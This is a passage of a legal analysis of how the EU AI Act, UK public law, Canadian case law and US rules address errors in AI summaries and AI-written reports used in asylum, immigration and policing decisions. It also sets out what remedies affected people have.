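Providers must make high-risk systems appropriately accurate and state the level of accuracy in the instructions. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and disregard its output. The office using the system must assign this oversight to trained staff with the authority to carry it out. It must also keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

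Before first using most of the listed systems, a public body must assess their impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The body must also generally tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The man in the example would learn that software had summarised his interview, but he would not necessarily get the summary.

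If the tool is exempt, he gets none of this. The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, although it must document its reasons and register the system. The public cannot see the part of the register that covers policing and asylum tools, so an applicant could not look up the tool to question its exemption.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the duties for listed systems were due to start.

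| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk systems, including rights impact assessments | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

An older system must comply sooner only if its design changes significantly. If an immigration office started using a high-risk tool in November 2026 and left its design unchanged, applicants might not get the Act's full protection until August 2030.

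The right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the rules that the Omnibus postponed. But it applies only to decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that the list already identifies these systems. An office could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, or that its tool is old enough for the longer delay to apply.

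The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but the European Union no longer requires them to guarantee a particular level of understanding. This makes it harder to hold an office accountable when a reviewer did not know that a summary could contain invented facts.

### The legal opinion on the Home Office's tools

The AI Act does not bind the Home Office, so asylum applicants in Britain depend on data protection law, human rights law and the general rules for official decisions. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, applies these to the department's two asylum tools. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned the opinion and published it in March 2026.

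Their firmest conclusion is that failing to tell applicants about the AI is "likely to be unlawful". They argue that, because a mistake could send someone back to persecution, fairness gives applicants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to see the summary. The Home Office had said it would not tell applicants because the tool was only an additional aid and caseworkers still had to review the full transcript. It could also argue that a summary is like a caseworker's private notes, which applicants do not normally see before a decision, but those notes come from somebody who has read the transcript. The applicant is also best placed to notice an error in the summary, such as one that confuses him with his brother.

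The barristers' other conclusions depend more on how caseworkers behave. Officials must consider all the relevant evidence, so a decision may be unlawful if a caseworker relied on a summary that left out something important. The barristers accept that "no issue would arise" if the caseworker properly considered all the original material. They also think that using AI need not breach the ban on returning people to torture, provided there are adequate safeguards and a person makes the decision.

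They also argue that, before adopting the tools, the Home Office had to make proper inquiries into how often they made mistakes, whether they led to worse decisions or treated some groups worse, and whether something simpler would work. For example, software could list the paragraphs in which an applicant describes being tortured, without summarising them. The department has since checked a sample of live summaries, which answers part of this criticism, but the checks did not measure the effect on decisions.

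The Open Rights Group opinion treats an inaccurate summary as a breach of the UK GDPR. A court might be more lenient about a single error that the Home Office corrected quickly, because the duty is to take reasonable steps to correct mistakes. The Home Office can refuse some data requests that would harm immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how that exemption would apply here. Their view is persuasive because the man already knows what he said at his interview.

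The headline of the press release from the campaign group Open Rights Group, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, is broader than the legal opinion supports. The barristers used "likely to be unlawful" to describe not telling applicants about the use of AI, and mostly described the other problems as significant risks. They were advising a critic of the tools, relied on public information, and wrote two months before the summary tool went live.

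In response, a government spokesperson quoted in Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* said that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that it would help trained officials make faster, high-quality decisions. Norris's assurance that caseworkers must read all the evidence is a good answer to the complaint about overlooked evidence if they do so, but it does not address the argument that applicants should see the summaries.

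Sara Alsherif, who runs the group's work on migrants' digital rights, called for an immediate ban. Alsherif and Deen, who sought a suspension in June, also asked the government to publish its assessments of both tools and provide remedies for the applicants affected. They report that the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the AI Playbook, the government's guide for departments, and referred to the pilots when explaining why. The barristers had thought courts were unlikely to enforce the Playbook directly, but expected it to influence what judges consider reasonable and fair.

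The opinion supports changing how the Home Office uses the tools more clearly than it supports a permanent ban. Showing applicants their summaries and linking each sentence to the transcript would meet its main objections. The case for suspending the tools until those changes are made is stronger than the case for a permanent ban, because a wrong removal may be irreversible and the benefit is modest. The barristers cite a report in *The Times* that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. At an assumed £30 an hour for a caseworker's time, the 23 minutes saved per case in the pilot were worth £11.50, so one extra appeal would cancel the savings from about 350 cases.

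### Canadian courts look at the decision, not the software

In *Haghshenas* (2023), Canada's Federal Court considered a refused work permit. The applicant objected that the immigration department had used Chinook, software that gathers information from applications for officers to review. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, even if software had assembled some of the material. The legal question was whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether anyone had used AI.

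This approach helps applicants because they do not have to prove that a machine caused the mistake. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a decision can be unreasonable if the official fundamentally misunderstood the evidence. Kémy Adé, whose refusal letter described someone else's job, would have had a strong case under that test even if the letter had not mentioned AI.

It works less well for an error that looks plausible. A judge who reads a sensible decision may have no reason to suspect that its facts came from a faulty summary, especially if the summary is not in the court file. Applicants also have little time to find out, because they normally have 15 days to ask for a court review of an immigration decision made in Canada and 60 days for one made abroad.

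Other Canadian rules partly fill this gap. A federal directive on automated decisions covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, and requires an impact assessment before use. Its other requirements, such as notice and explanation, become stricter as the likely effect on people grows. Privacy regulations require federal bodies to keep personal information for at least two years after using it in a decision about someone. A summary that an officer relied on should therefore still exist when the applicant asks for it.

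### American rules on police reports and machine evidence

California's law on AI-written police reports, which took effect in January 2026, requires departments to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the final report. A defence lawyer can then see whether the software or the officer introduced a false sentence. Departments must also keep a record of who used the program and which recordings it used. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm having reviewed it. Utah's law requires less, but it also calls for a disclosure and the officer's confirmation that the report is accurate.

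Disclosure helps only if somebody compares the report with the recording. If a defendant is offered a short sentence for a quick guilty plea, a lawyer may never make that comparison. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over, before a guilty plea, material that merely undermines a witness's credibility. Prosecutors could argue that this includes an AI draft showing how little an officer wrote.

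Defendants face another obstacle when police use a false statement to obtain a search warrant. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant must show that the officer included the statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth before the court will consider whether the warrant could stand without it. An officer who carelessly missed an AI hallucination was negligent, which is not enough. The defendant could argue that the officer was reckless to sign an AI-generated draft without reading it, and a record of how quickly the officer signed would help to prove this.

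For trials, the federal courts' rule-makers published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would count as expert opinion. The party would have to show that the evidence meets the standard for expert testimony, including that it rests on enough data and a reliable method. The rule could help exclude an AI analysis of a recording if nobody can explain the analysis. It would probably not cover an AI-written police report that an officer has adopted as a personal account, because the words would legally count as the officer's.

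### From a false sentence to a remedy

The asylum example shows how these rules work together. Suppose the man applied in Britain and has just received a refusal. It rejects his account as not credible without mentioning the summary, and nobody has told him there was one. He has no particular reason to ask about AI, and may assume the caseworker simply did not believe him.

He normally has 14 days to appeal to an independent tribunal. He can also ask for his data, but the Home Office has a month to reply and can take two more months if the request is complex. He therefore has to appeal before he knows what went wrong. A lawyer would probably lodge the appeal at once and add the details later, but someone without a lawyer may not know this is possible.

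The appeal is his best remedy because the tribunal decides for itself whether he would be in danger, so he does not have to prove anything about AI. If the Home Office relies on the supposed contradiction, he needs only the transcript to show that he always said he was at work, even if the office has deleted the summary.

Delay is then the main obstacle. More than 80,000 people were waiting for asylum appeals at the end of 2025, 91% more than a year earlier, according to the European refugee network ECRE. An applicant may wait many months for a judge to correct an error that a caseworker could have found in a few minutes.

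People with no right to this kind of appeal must ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. In England and Wales they must act promptly, and within three months at the latest. Under *E v Home Secretary* (2004), a court can overturn a decision for a mistake of fact if the true fact is established and objectively verifiable, the applicant was not to blame for the mistake, and the mistake played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning. A transcript is good evidence of what someone said, so many hallucinations in summaries should meet this test. The court must still normally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the result would have been much the same without the mistake.

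These tests are easier for applicants to meet than the usual rule for compensation, which requires proof that the error probably caused the loss. In the earlier example, errors changed the result in 20 of 60 refusals, but nobody could tell which 20, so all 60 people would fail the compensation test. But the chance that any one of them would have been refused without the errors is only two-thirds. That is arguably not "highly likely", so all 60 might obtain a new decision if the false statements had played a material part.

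A claim under data protection law may be easier, because it can cover the distress caused by the false record itself. The EU Court held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone does not entitle someone to compensation, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The deleted summary matters much more for this claim, because without it the man may be unable to prove that the office held false data about him. Claims under Britain's Human Rights Act normally have a one-year deadline, which could pass before his appeal ends.

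A new EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will give people injured by a faulty medical product a better chance of compensation. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume, in some technically complex cases, that a product was defective or that it caused the harm. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not the loss of a residence permit. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove that AI caused other kinds of harm, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

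Even if the man wins his appeal, the false sentence may remain in his file. Another official could find it years later, when he applies for citizenship or for his family to join him, and also conclude that he changed his story. He should therefore ask the Home Office to correct the summary and every record that repeats it, and to tell anyone who received a copy about the correction.
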